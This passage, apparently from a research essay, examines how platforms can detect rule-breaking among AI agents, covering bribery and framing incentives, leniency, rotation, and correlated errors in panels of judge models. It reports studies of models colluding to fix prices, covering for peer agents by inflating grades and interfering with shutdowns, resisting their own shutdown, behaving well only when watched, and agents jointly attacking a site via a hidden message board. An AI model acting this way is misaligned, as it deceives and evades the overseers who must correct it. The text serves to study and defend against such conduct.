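Silence is harder to buy when there are more witnesses. If ten agents saw the violation and any of them could report it, the violator would have to divide its 100 among all ten. Each would receive at most 6, so a reward slightly above 6 for the first report would be enough, provided that the ten don't act as a group.

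Spot checks also help. Suppose the platform independently checks 20% of cases and fines a monitor 200 for concealing a violation. A violator that buys the monitor's silence still faces the sanction one time in five, so it will pay at most 80, which is worth 48 to the monitor. The monitor also expects to lose 40 in fines, so a reward of 8 is enough, instead of 60.

### Why larger rewards invite framing

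*Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) gives the example of a police officer who earns a bonus for every driver caught running a red light. The bonus gives the officer less reason to take bribes but more reason to accuse drivers who stopped. The paper distinguishes three kinds of misconduct. In bribery, the supervisor accepts a payment for a false report that helps the agent. In extortion, the supervisor obtains a payment by threatening a false report that would hurt the agent. In framing, the supervisor files the harmful report after the threat fails.

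In the example above, a monitor that can get a false accusation accepted earns 60 by reporting an innocent agent. The innocent agent would also pay up to 100 to escape the sanction, but the monitor would keep only 60 of that. If the reward is above 60, the agent can't offer a large enough bribe, and the monitor does best by framing it.

How far a platform can avoid this depends on how accurate its verifier is. Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of correct reports and 5% of false ones. A violator expects to lose only 80 from a report, so it will offer a bribe worth at most 48 to the monitor. A reward of about 61 for each accepted report and a penalty of about 3 for each rejected one are just enough to make both bribes and false accusations unprofitable. If the verifier instead accepts half of all false reports, the reward and the penalty must both be 80. An honest monitor would then lose 80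 on one report in five, and many monitors might prefer not to report at all. These figures leave out what an agent gains when the platform removes its rival. Including that gain would raise the necessary penalty further.

In Khalil and colleagues' own model, a supervisor may find proof that an agent worked, proof that it shirked, or nothing conclusive. She can hide evidence by herself but needs the agent's help to forge it. If she finds nothing conclusive, the agent may pay her to help forge proof that it worked. To prevent this, the principal must reward her for reporting that she found nothing. But the reward also tempts her to hide genuine proof of work, or to demand money from a hard-working agent for revealing it.

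They conclude that the principal should never permit extortion but may do best to permit some bribery. An agent that has no proof of its work pays the bribe, so the bribe acts as a penalty and preserves some incentive to work. Extortion takes money from an agent that did what it should. The result assumes that the supervisor is accurate enough to be worth employing and that the agent can't dictate the size of the bribe. It only weakly supports tolerating bribes on a platform, because the model's principal cares only about the agent's effort and its own costs, whereas a concealed violation may harm users.

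The dilemma largely disappears if agents can't forge evidence, even by working together. This is another advantage of the proof that Alechina and colleagues require in their token scheme.

### When mutual silence is stable

Two agents that both break the rules can cover for each other without paying each other. Suppose each gains 10 per round from violations that the other overlooks. Either could earn a reward of 60 by reporting the other, but doing so would end the arrangement. Reporting is the better choice only if the agent expects fewer than six more rounds with its partner. If the violations are worth 20 per round, that threshold falls to three rounds.

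*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the conditions that make collusion last among people and firms. The group is small, its members deal with each other repeatedly and can observe each other's conduct, and the stakes are high. It also helps if newcomers find it hard to enter, the group can punish members that stop cooperating, and outside monitoring is weak. Many of the shared systems proposed for AI agents meet several of these conditions, particularly where a fixed set of agents works together for a long time and keeps a common log.

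An agent can punish a partner for reporting only if it knows who reported. The platform in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations kept accusers anonymous. That protects a reporter well among 64 agents, but in a group of three, the two that remain can easily work out who reported.

Permanent removal protects the agent that reports, because the removed agent can't retaliate. If there are only two agents, whichever reports first is safe, so neither has much reason to cover for the other in exchange for future silence. This protection disappears if other members retaliate on the removed agent's behalf, or if its owner runs more agents on the same platform.

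It is less certain how many agents make silence unstable. Davies and Olczak (2008), in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, call it conventional wisdom that collusion is more likely among fewer and more similar firms, but note that empirical research has established few facts. They add that the usual theory of repeated games fits tacit collusion better than explicit agreements. LLM agents can make explicit agreements with very little effort if they have a channel to talk in.

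### Collusion in simulated markets

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested agents with and without such a channel. Three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. This is a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete by setting prices and buyers prefer the cheapest. Undercutting should push prices down almost to the wholesale price, so the sellers have a shared interest in not competing.

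When the agents had a private channel, one warned in the first round that a price war would hurt everyone's margins, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because identical sellers in full competition would also charge the same price. Telling collusion from competition therefore requires checking whether the price stays well above cost.

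The agents in this game had no rule to enforce on each other. The second *Institutional AI* paper, published by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in January 2026, included one in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and a product's price falls as total output rises. The paper gave two LLM agents two products to sell. The agents could see past quantities, prices and profits but couldn't message each other. They could still collude by dividing the market, with each firm concentrating on a different product.

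The researchers compared three regimes, with 90 runs of each. The first had no governance. In the second, each agent's prompt prohibited collusion and market division, but nobody enforced the ban. The third was a public system of escalating penalties. A program used fixed thresholds to detect signs of coordination in the market data. It first issued a warning, then imposed fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit, and it could suspend a firm for several rounds. Firms could return to good standing by competing again.

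Each run received a grade from 0 to 4, based on how much more the firms specialised, and how much more each product's sales were concentrated in one firm, than they would if both acted independently:

| Regime | Average grade | Strong or severe collusion (3–4) | Severe collusion (4) | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% | 76,711 |
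| Escalating penalties | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% | 66,815 |

The prohibition made no reliable difference. It reduced Grok-4 Fast's average grade from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60. A detailed written rule was enough to prevent violations in Abdullah X's workflow for confidential files, but the forbidden act there was a single step that the agent could recognise. Market division emerges over many rounds, and each choice can look like ordinary business.

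Penalties reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. But announcing them wasn't enough, since the program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and suspended firms 12 times. The first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average.

The grade may overstate the improvement. The program monitored concentration and specialisation, which also determine the grade, so agents could improve their grade by staying just under the program's thresholds. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that fixed thresholds encourage this. The fall in profits suggests that the firms did compete more, although fines account for part of the fall.

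The result supports public penalties with a central detector, not peer enforcement. The program could read every firm's output and had no share in the profits of collusion. If the platform had relied on reports from the two firms, its only witnesses would have been the firms that profited from dividing the market.

### Protection that nobody asked for

An agent may also cover for another when it has nothing to gain. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, reports this in all eight models it tested. These were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT 5.2, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7.

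In each scenario, the model under test had an ordinary office task that affected another AI agent. In some scenarios, it graded the other agent's work, which the researchers had arranged to deserve a low grade. The model had information that a low grade would lead to the other agent's shutdown. In other scenarios, it managed files on a server that held the other agent. The model also came across a record of its past work with that agent. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Song said that the prompt didn't mention protecting the other agent.

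The models nevertheless protected the other agent in ways that included inflating grades, interfering with the shutdown and behaving properly only when they believed someone was watching. The rate varied by model and scenario, up to 99%. Models protected even agents they recognised as uncooperative, but protected cooperative ones more.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, explains that the researchers varied the relationship through a record of past cooperation, summed up in a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one. In most scenarios, the models again protected peers more when the relationship was better, but the size of the effect was less stable. GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team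 also got different results for Gemini 3 Flash when it repeated its own test, perhaps because Google had changed the model.

Some models, especially the two from Anthropic, also openly refused to do a task that would shut down a peer. An open refusal is much less harmful to enforcement than a false grade, because the operator then knows to find another evaluator.

A smaller experiment suggests a related problem, that information about a peer can make a model more likely to resist its own shutdown. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, asked four models to make decisions about their own shutdown, with and without such information. GPT-4o's rate of resistance rose from 1% to 43% when it had the information, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 2% to 83%. The four models fell into three groups, one of which complied fully, so the behaviour isn't inevitable.

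### Loyalty, imitation or confusion?

Critics in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* doubt that these results show anything like loyalty. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai notes that models learn from human writing and that people tend to protect each other, so the models may just be imitating them. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thinks it more accurate to say that models are "just doing weird things". Others suspect that the models recognised an artificial test and played along. Potter replied that the team had never claimed the models had a genuine motive, and that "peer-preservation" describes only the outcome.

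The replication partly supports the critics. When its author replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade, the models protected the human about as much. This counts against solidarity among AI systems as the explanation and fits the idea that models have learned a general reluctance to harm colleagues. Confusion is a less convincing explanation, at least for Kimi K2.5. In 99% of the transcripts in which it misbehaved, its written reasoning mentioned the conflict with its instructions and included a justification. However, that figure relies on another model's classification of the transcripts, and written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why a model acts as it does.

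More reasoning didn't consistently reduce protection either. As reasoning effort increased, protection became more common in Gemini 3 Flash and less common in Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5.2.

Sharing a model doesn't by itself make agents loyal. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, at first without knowing about each other. They soon took each other for saboteurs and began to sabotage each other's work. Some groups later negotiated a truce, including 98% of those running on Claude Mythos 5. The marketing agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations were likewise quick to accuse their rivals. A model that wrongly excuses a former colleague may therefore accuse an innocent competitor in another setting, and a platform has to prepare for both.

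A missing report does the same damage to the platform whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If models cover for each other in response to a description of their relationship, the operator can withhold that description. The evaluator could get only the work to be graded, without the author's name, the history of their cooperation or the consequences of a low grade. This is much easier than outbidding a bribe, but it won't work where evaluators deal every day with the agents they judge.

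### Leniency for the first to confess

Competition authorities have long broken up groups whose members all profit from silence. Their best-known tool is leniency, which gives immunity to the first member to confess and provide evidence. In the European truck cartel, the manufacturer MAN revealed the scheme and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the other manufacturers paid €2.93 billion between them. Idowu and colleagues propose the same for AI agents, with smaller benefits for those that confess later.

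Leniency works by making partners distrust each other. Suppose two colluding agents each expect to gain 30 more from silence, the sanction is 100, and the operator has a 10% chance of discovering them unaided. If both stay silent, each expects to gain 30 − 10 = 20 after allowing for the risk of the sanction, so immunity alone would not persuade either to confess. But an agent whose partner confesses first loses 100. An agent that thinks the chance of this is greater than one in six does better to confess.

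A similar idea can work without a confession. Idowu and colleagues describe a rule that Banerjee proposed in 2023 for software that sets prices. If the other sellers punish the first one to cut its price by cutting theirs, the platform guarantees the first seller's revenue. In theory, this makes every seller want to cut first, so prices return to a competitive level and the platform never has to pay.

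The race to confess breaks down if both agents belong to the same owner, because the owner decides for both and neither has to fear that the other will confess first. Silence is worth 40 to the owner, while a confession by one agent brings a sanction of 100 on the other. Extending immunity to all of the owner's agents removes that sanction but still leaves the owner no better off than staying silent. To make immunity attractive, the operator would have to raise its chance of detecting the collusion itself above 30%, or pay for confessions. Leniency should therefore treat all the agents of one owner as a single party. It can still set owners against each other, but it does little against a group run by one company. It also requires reliable records of ownership, which are hard to keep when anyone can copy an agent or relaunch it under a new name.

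Leniency is even less of an incentive for an agent with no stake of its own. The evaluators in the peer-preservation tests earned nothing by protecting their peers, so the operator had no profit to outbid. An LLM may also not respond to a threatened fine unless it is instructed to care about it. An owner that has to pay the fine has a reason to care and could instruct its agents to report what they know, but they might not follow those instructions.

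Idowu and colleagues argue that an agent, unlike a firm that fixes prices, may drift into a collusive pattern without representing it as collusion, and so have nothing to confess. Agents that do recognize collusion might take turns colluding and confessing to collect rewards. An operator can limit this by confiscating what the confessor earned from the violation and offering no reward beyond immunity. Agents could still make false confessions that implicate innocent partners, so leniency requires confessions to be verified as reliably as any other report.

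### Rotation and outside audits

Rotating partners undermines mutual silence by limiting repeated contact between the same agents. Tirole argues that organisations may deliberately keep relationships short for this reason, and cites the mobile corps of French civil servants and the anonymous reviewers of academic journals. In the earlier example, silence was the better choice only if two agents expected more than six further rounds together. If the platform changes partners at random every three rounds, an agent can gain at most 30 by overlooking its current partner's violations, which is less than the 60 it would gain by reporting.

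Idowu and colleagues also suggest rotating model versions and monitoring agents. For LLM agents, the platform must clear or restrict memory as well, since a stored trust score can carry an old relationship into a new pairing. Even then, rotation would reduce unrequested protection but not eliminate it, because models also protected peers with whom they had cooperated badly. Rotation can also weaken monitoring, because a monitor that knows an agent's work well is more likely to notice when something is wrong. If agents change names, only the platform can keep the reputations on which mechanisms such as EscRepVote depend.

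A platform can also try to make its agents more varied. Idowu and colleagues cite research by Keppo and others in which using more agents and more diverse algorithms reduced collusion among LLM agents. In the Cournot experiment, however, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. With only two firms, the market may have been so favourable to collusion that variety made no difference.

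Outside auditors don't profit from staying silent and, ideally, have no continuing relationship with the agents they examine. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team that trains agents for performance shouldn't control the thresholds for detecting collusion. They also want some audits to be random, so that agents can't behave well only when they expect an inspection. Tirole is more cautious about auditors' independence, noting that an auditor may side with the firm it examines, and that a special police unit for investigating the police raises the question of who will watch that unit. An auditor that the same company hires every year also has a continuing relationship with that company.

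An audit of AI agents must also be able to recognise collusion. Idowu and colleagues warn that shared training data or similar designs can make agents act alike without coordinating. If two copies of a model both approve a misleading advertisement, they may be covering for its author or may both have missed the problem. An auditor can rerun the evaluation with the author's identity removed. If the copies now object, their earlier approval probably depended on who the author was. If they approve again, the platform may need a judge built on a different model.

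## How much is a second opinion worth when agents share a model?

A platform can use several judges instead of one and follow the majority. This corrects a mistake only when most of the judges avoid it. Agents built on the same model, or on models with similar training, may make many of the same mistakes.

### Why majority votes need independent voters

The usual argument for panels is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If judges all have the same chance of being right, that chance is above 50%, and they make their mistakes independently, then the majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows, and approaches certainty. When each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time on a panel of three, 90% on a panel of nine, and 98% on a panel of 25.

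The theorem also implies that adding judges makes the verdict less accurate when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If each judge recognises a subtle kind of violation only 40% of the time, a majority of nine will recognise it only 27% of the time.

Adding judges may not improve accuracy if they aren't independent. If one judge is right 70% of the time, nine copies that always give the same verdict are also right 70% of the time. Real panels fall somewhere between full independence and identical verdicts.

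### The effective number of votes

A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys shows where a panel falls:

effective number of votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the correlation between two judges' errors, averaged over all pairs. To measure φ, an experimenter gives the judges cases with known answers, records a 1 for each mistake and a 0 for each correct verdict, and correlates the records of each pair. Judges that err independently have a φ of 0, and judges that always err on the same cases have a φ of 1.

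The formula is based on the variance of a panel's average error. With k independent judges, that variance is 1/k of a single judge's. A correlation of φ between judges' errors multiplies it by 1 + (k − 1)φ, because each judge's errors tend to coincide with those of the other k − 1. For nine judges with φ = 0.391, the multiplier is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.13, so the panel provides as much information as 9 ÷ 4.13 = 2.18 independent judges.

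| Judges | Effective votes if φ = 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 20 | 2.37 |
| 100 | 2.52 |

The effective number of judges can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, however many the operator adds. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) caution in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that this number summarises lost information, and that it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be or mean that two or three judges could replace the panel.

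### Nine judges from seven families

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026), which tested a panel of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Most of the tests concerned language inference. In the main test, each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted their most common label as the right answer.

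Kohli also simulated how the panel would have done if its members had kept their individual error rates but erred independently. The first three rows of the table are inference datasets, and the last is a task in which judges choose the better of two responses to a prompt.

| Dataset (1,000 items each) | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
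| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

On MNLI, the panel fell 22 percentage points short of the prediction. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The judges agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. A platform that removes an agent only after a unanimous verdict could still remove many agents wrongly.

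More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%, even though the weights came from the answer key. The Dawid–Skene method, which infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes, lowered accuracy to 70.7%. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap on any dataset. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.456.

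Kohli's judges weren't looking for violations, so the figure of 2.18 can't be applied directly to a panel that reviews advertisements or agent logs. The judges also had no stake in the verdict, unlike rivals on a marketing platform. Many of the MNLI items were ambiguous. At least 80% of the people agreed on only 179 of them, so some of the judges' "errors" were on items that people also disagreed about. But even on those 179 clearer items, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would provide 5.8 effective votes on the full dataset.

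### Wrong answers that models share

Evidence from a much larger set of models supports the same conclusion. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from the Helm leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard. If models chose among the wrong answers at random, those figures would be 33% and 13%.

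Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and architectures differed. An operator that upgrades its judges can therefore expect fewer mistakes, but the whole panel may share a larger proportion of those that remain.

Hossain and colleagues found this pattern in newer models that chose between pairs of responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each matched the reference answer 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which leaves 1.41 effective votes out of three. Five small open-weight models averaged only 66% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.20, which leaves 2.77 effective votes out of five.

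The closest test of a panel of copies is to ask one model the same question repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used experiments by 53 people on a graduate course, who put each difficult four-option question to a model 50 times. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed. The majority answer was right in 52% of those cases and 48% of all cases, so high agreement was very weak evidence that an answer was correct. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and a current one would answer more of these questions correctly, but its copies could still repeat its mistakes.

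*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an even higher correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The average was 0.77, compared with the 0.1–0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. The 0.77 figure overstates how similarly the models reason. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so any surprising outcome gives every forecaster a large error in the same direction. If two forecasters answered 50% to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1.

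### Hard cases and faulty answer keys

Judges can err together because they share a blind spot or because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose two judges each err on 5% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones, and their errors are independent on any given case. If half the cases are hard, their errors across all cases have a correlation of 0.21, even though the judges share no blind spot.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method that estimates each question's difficulty from the models' answers, then checks whether two models err together more often than that difficulty predicts. Most of the excess correlations shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

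This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because if every model gets a question wrong for the same reason, the method counts the question as hard. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess correlation when they analysed only OpenAI's models, but it emerged as they added models from other companies. On the more varied Hugging Face leaderboard, models also clustered more by developer and family than by skill. They conclude that some real similarity exists there, but can't tell whether it does on Helm.

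Agents can make the same error because their shared model has a blind spot or because the case is hard for everyone. A majority vote won't cancel the error either way, but the right remedy depends on the cause. A judge built on a different model may correct a blind spot, while a hard case needs better evidence.

Faulty answer keys can also make judges' errors look correlated. When the key is wrong on a question, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. Suppose two judges are each right 96% of the time and err independently, but 4% of the answers in the key are wrong. Each judge then appears to be 92% accurate, and their apparent errors have a correlation of 0.46. If the judges are right only 65% of the time, the same key produces a correlation of 0.01. Faulty keys could therefore explain part of the finding that better models share more errors.

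Such faults are common enough to matter. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that a recheck of 5,984 questions from MMLU, the test behind the Helm data, flagged 374 of them, or 6.25%. Flagged questions could therefore account for up to about two-fifths of the apparent errors of a model that scores 85%, but at most an eighth for a model that scores 50%. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces most faulty labels to the way a test was built. For example, a test may count a response as correct because it follows a formatting rule, even though the other response serves the user better. Other faults come from uncorrected mistakes in older tests or from questions without a single best answer.

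Hossain and colleagues checked for both problems. Allowing for difficulty barely changed the average correlation between their frontier models on the main dataset, from 0.465 to 0.467. But they measured difficulty by the errors of weaker models, which may miss questions that are hard only for strong ones. When they flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation among their ten weaker judges rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But faulty labels matter least for weak judges, as the calculation above shows. The figure of 0.56 for the three frontier judges is therefore less certain than the lower figures for small models.

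### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers faced this problem long before LLMs. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. Its advocates expected the versions to fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

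Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project with each other. They then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

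Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. In a questionnaire, the programmers had named surprisingly similar parts of the task as the most difficult. Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of inaccuracies.

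*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the original experiment with AI coding agents and supports its result. There were 429 cases of simultaneous failure among its 48 programs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Programs failed in similar ways even when different agents had written them in different languages. Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures considerably, so judges can be useful even when their errors are correlated.

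The experiment also traced the shared faults to a few weaknesses in the specification. A vague rule could similarly lead a panel of judges to make the same mistake. If the rules don't specify whether "clinically inspired" counts as a medical claim, every judge may interpret the phrase the same way, and the operator would do better to rewrite the rule than to replace the judges.

### Do models go easy on their own copies?

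A judge that favoured its own copies would be worse than a redundant one. In the most relevant test, *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate how risky or correct an action was, such as a change to a program or an email containing confidential documents. The model saw the action either in a new conversation or in one where it appeared to have just taken it.

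Models rated the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve insecure code that they had written after reading a malicious instruction. The bias also made the ratings less informative. When models rated code in a new conversation, their ratings separated working code from failing code with a score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.89 when a model rated code in the same reply in which it wrote it. Letting models reason longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

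Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, usually less than half a point on a ten-point scale. A copy that reviews another copy's work in a new conversation should therefore be largely free of this bias. Khullar and colleagues advise against asking for the review inside the original conversation, even though reusing text the model has already processed is cheaper. They also warn that tests on code written by others can miss the bias, since it is strongest when a model rates its own output.

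Other studies examine whether judges prefer text from their own model over other text. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), most judges favoured responses from their own model or family more than human raters and unrelated judges did. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) looked at cases where a judge's own answer was wrong. Judges that recognised the answer as their own were much more likely to favour it, with a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and preference. The paper also studies small wording changes that make an answer harder to recognise.

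The evidence is mixed. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a judge with the same weights as the writer gained no more from reading the writer's accounts than a judge from another model family. But the judge with the shared weights had only 7 billion parameters, so its general weakness may have hidden a small preference.

Shared errors can also look like favouritism. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because wrong answers earned credit when they matched wrong answers in the key. Leniency could not have caused this, since the marking consisted only of comparing answers.

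These results suggest that a platform should worry more about shared errors than about reviewers being loyal to copies of themselves, if reviews happen in new conversations. None of these experiments gave the reviewer a history with the agent it was judging, and *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that such a history can lead a model to protect an agent.

### When many copies break a rule at once

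Copies of the same model that share a misjudgment fail to recognise a violation. The same prompt or situation can also lead many copies to commit the violation themselves, and a better judge doesn't solve that problem if nobody reports the case.

Suppose 20 agents share a platform and each breaks a rule in 10% of situations. If they act independently, about two break the rule in a typical situation and 18 can report it. Now suppose the agents are copies that all break the rule in the same kind of situation, which arises 10% of the time. Each agent's violation rate is still 10%, so testing agents one at a time would not distinguish the two cases. But whenever a violation occurs, no honest agent remains to report it. A protocol designed to tolerate a limited number of faulty agents would also fail in those situations.

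In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, sees signs of this in the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. Anderson also suggests why none of the agents reported the group. An agent was unlikely to find the hidden message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that saw the most evidence were also the least inclined to report it.

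Anderson describes two ways misconduct could become widespread. One agent's idea can spread to others through messages, or many agents can encounter the same trigger in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository or a popular website. Filtering messages might slow the first but would not affect the second, because each agent reads the trigger directly.

The incident doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring systems for these evaluations and was using models with fewer restrictions on hacking. Copies also don't always act alike. The DeepMind agents split after discovering different things at different times, which left some of them in a position to object.

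Anderson recommends that monitors run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from another family. In the example above, if 10 of the 20 agents ran on a model that the trigger didn't affect, 10 potential witnesses would remain. No experiment has shown how often a trigger affects one family but not another. Models from different companies may well respond to some of the same pressures. The UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had also coordinated across test runs that were supposed to be separate.

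### Making a second opinion worth more

Choosing judges from different families reduces shared misjudgment only slightly. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different families.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why changing families may achieve so little. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both accept it is

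p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the addition from correlated errors. Suppose two judges each clear 20% of the violations they see:

| Each judge's error rate | Correlation | Violations that both judges clear |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

The correlations of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them are averages from Gorbett and colleagues, who read true-or-false judgments from the internal activity of 15 open-weight models. With the method that produced these averages, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With another method, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The last row of the table shows that halving each judge's error rate would help much more than changing families.

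Combining strong and weak models reduces correlation further, but the more diverse votes are useful only if the added judges are accurate enough. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six frontier models, the effective number of votes rose from 1.88 to 3.83. On their main dataset, the larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% without the others. On a safety dataset, the larger panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

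Even a different kind of judge may repeat the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary LLM judges with two "decision models" from different vendors. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The results don't show whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading or unstated conventions in the grading rules.

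Giving judges different evidence may help more than using different models. Ye and Steinhardt's verifier had no product description. Nine judges without one would all struggle to recognise an invented benefit, while a single judge with one could compare it with the advertisement. A platform could give one judge the advertisement and the product description, another the customers' complaints, and a third the seller's earlier posts. No study has measured how much this reduces the correlation between judges' errors, and a judge that sees only part of the evidence may make more mistakes.

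Checks that don't rely on a model avoid the models' shared blind spots. A platform can run a program's tests, count the rows of a table or compare a claimed payment with the ledger. Such checks have faults too, as when the DeepMind agents exploited the proof grader. They also cover only rules that a program can test, so misleading wording will usually still need a judge.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for shared errors on claims that have a clear opposite. The operator asks each model separately whether "this post follows the rule" and "this post breaks the rule" are true. If both models accept both statements, they certainly share an error, and the operator can tell without knowing the right answer. The check can't detect an error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, and models trained to be consistent will make mostly errors of that kind.

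Disagreement between judges is also a useful warning. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that set the signals to red whenever its two programs gave different results. A platform could likewise postpone a sanction when its judges disagree. In Kohli's main test, the panel's majority was right on 91% of unanimous items but only 63% of split ones, so extra checks would be most productive on split votes. The platform would still have to check a sample of unanimous verdicts, because judges who make the same error don't disagree.

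An operator can measure the correlation on its own platform with a set of trusted cases, including planted violations of the kind Rahman proposed. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes became stable after about 200 items, but those judges were wrong about a third of the time. A judge that errs on 8% of cases makes only about 16 mistakes in 200, which is too few for a precise estimate. The trusted cases should also resemble what violators do. An agent that finds wording that fools one copy of a judge can use it against every copy, and a correlation measured on ordinary posts would not reveal that weakness.

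## What does Byzantine fault tolerance guarantee?

Someone has to collect the judges' votes and announce the verdict. If the agents on a platform have rival owners, they may not trust any one party to do this, especially since a dishonest host can uphold false reports. The agents can exchange votes directly, but then a dishonest agent can tell one peer that it voted to punish and another that it voted to acquit.

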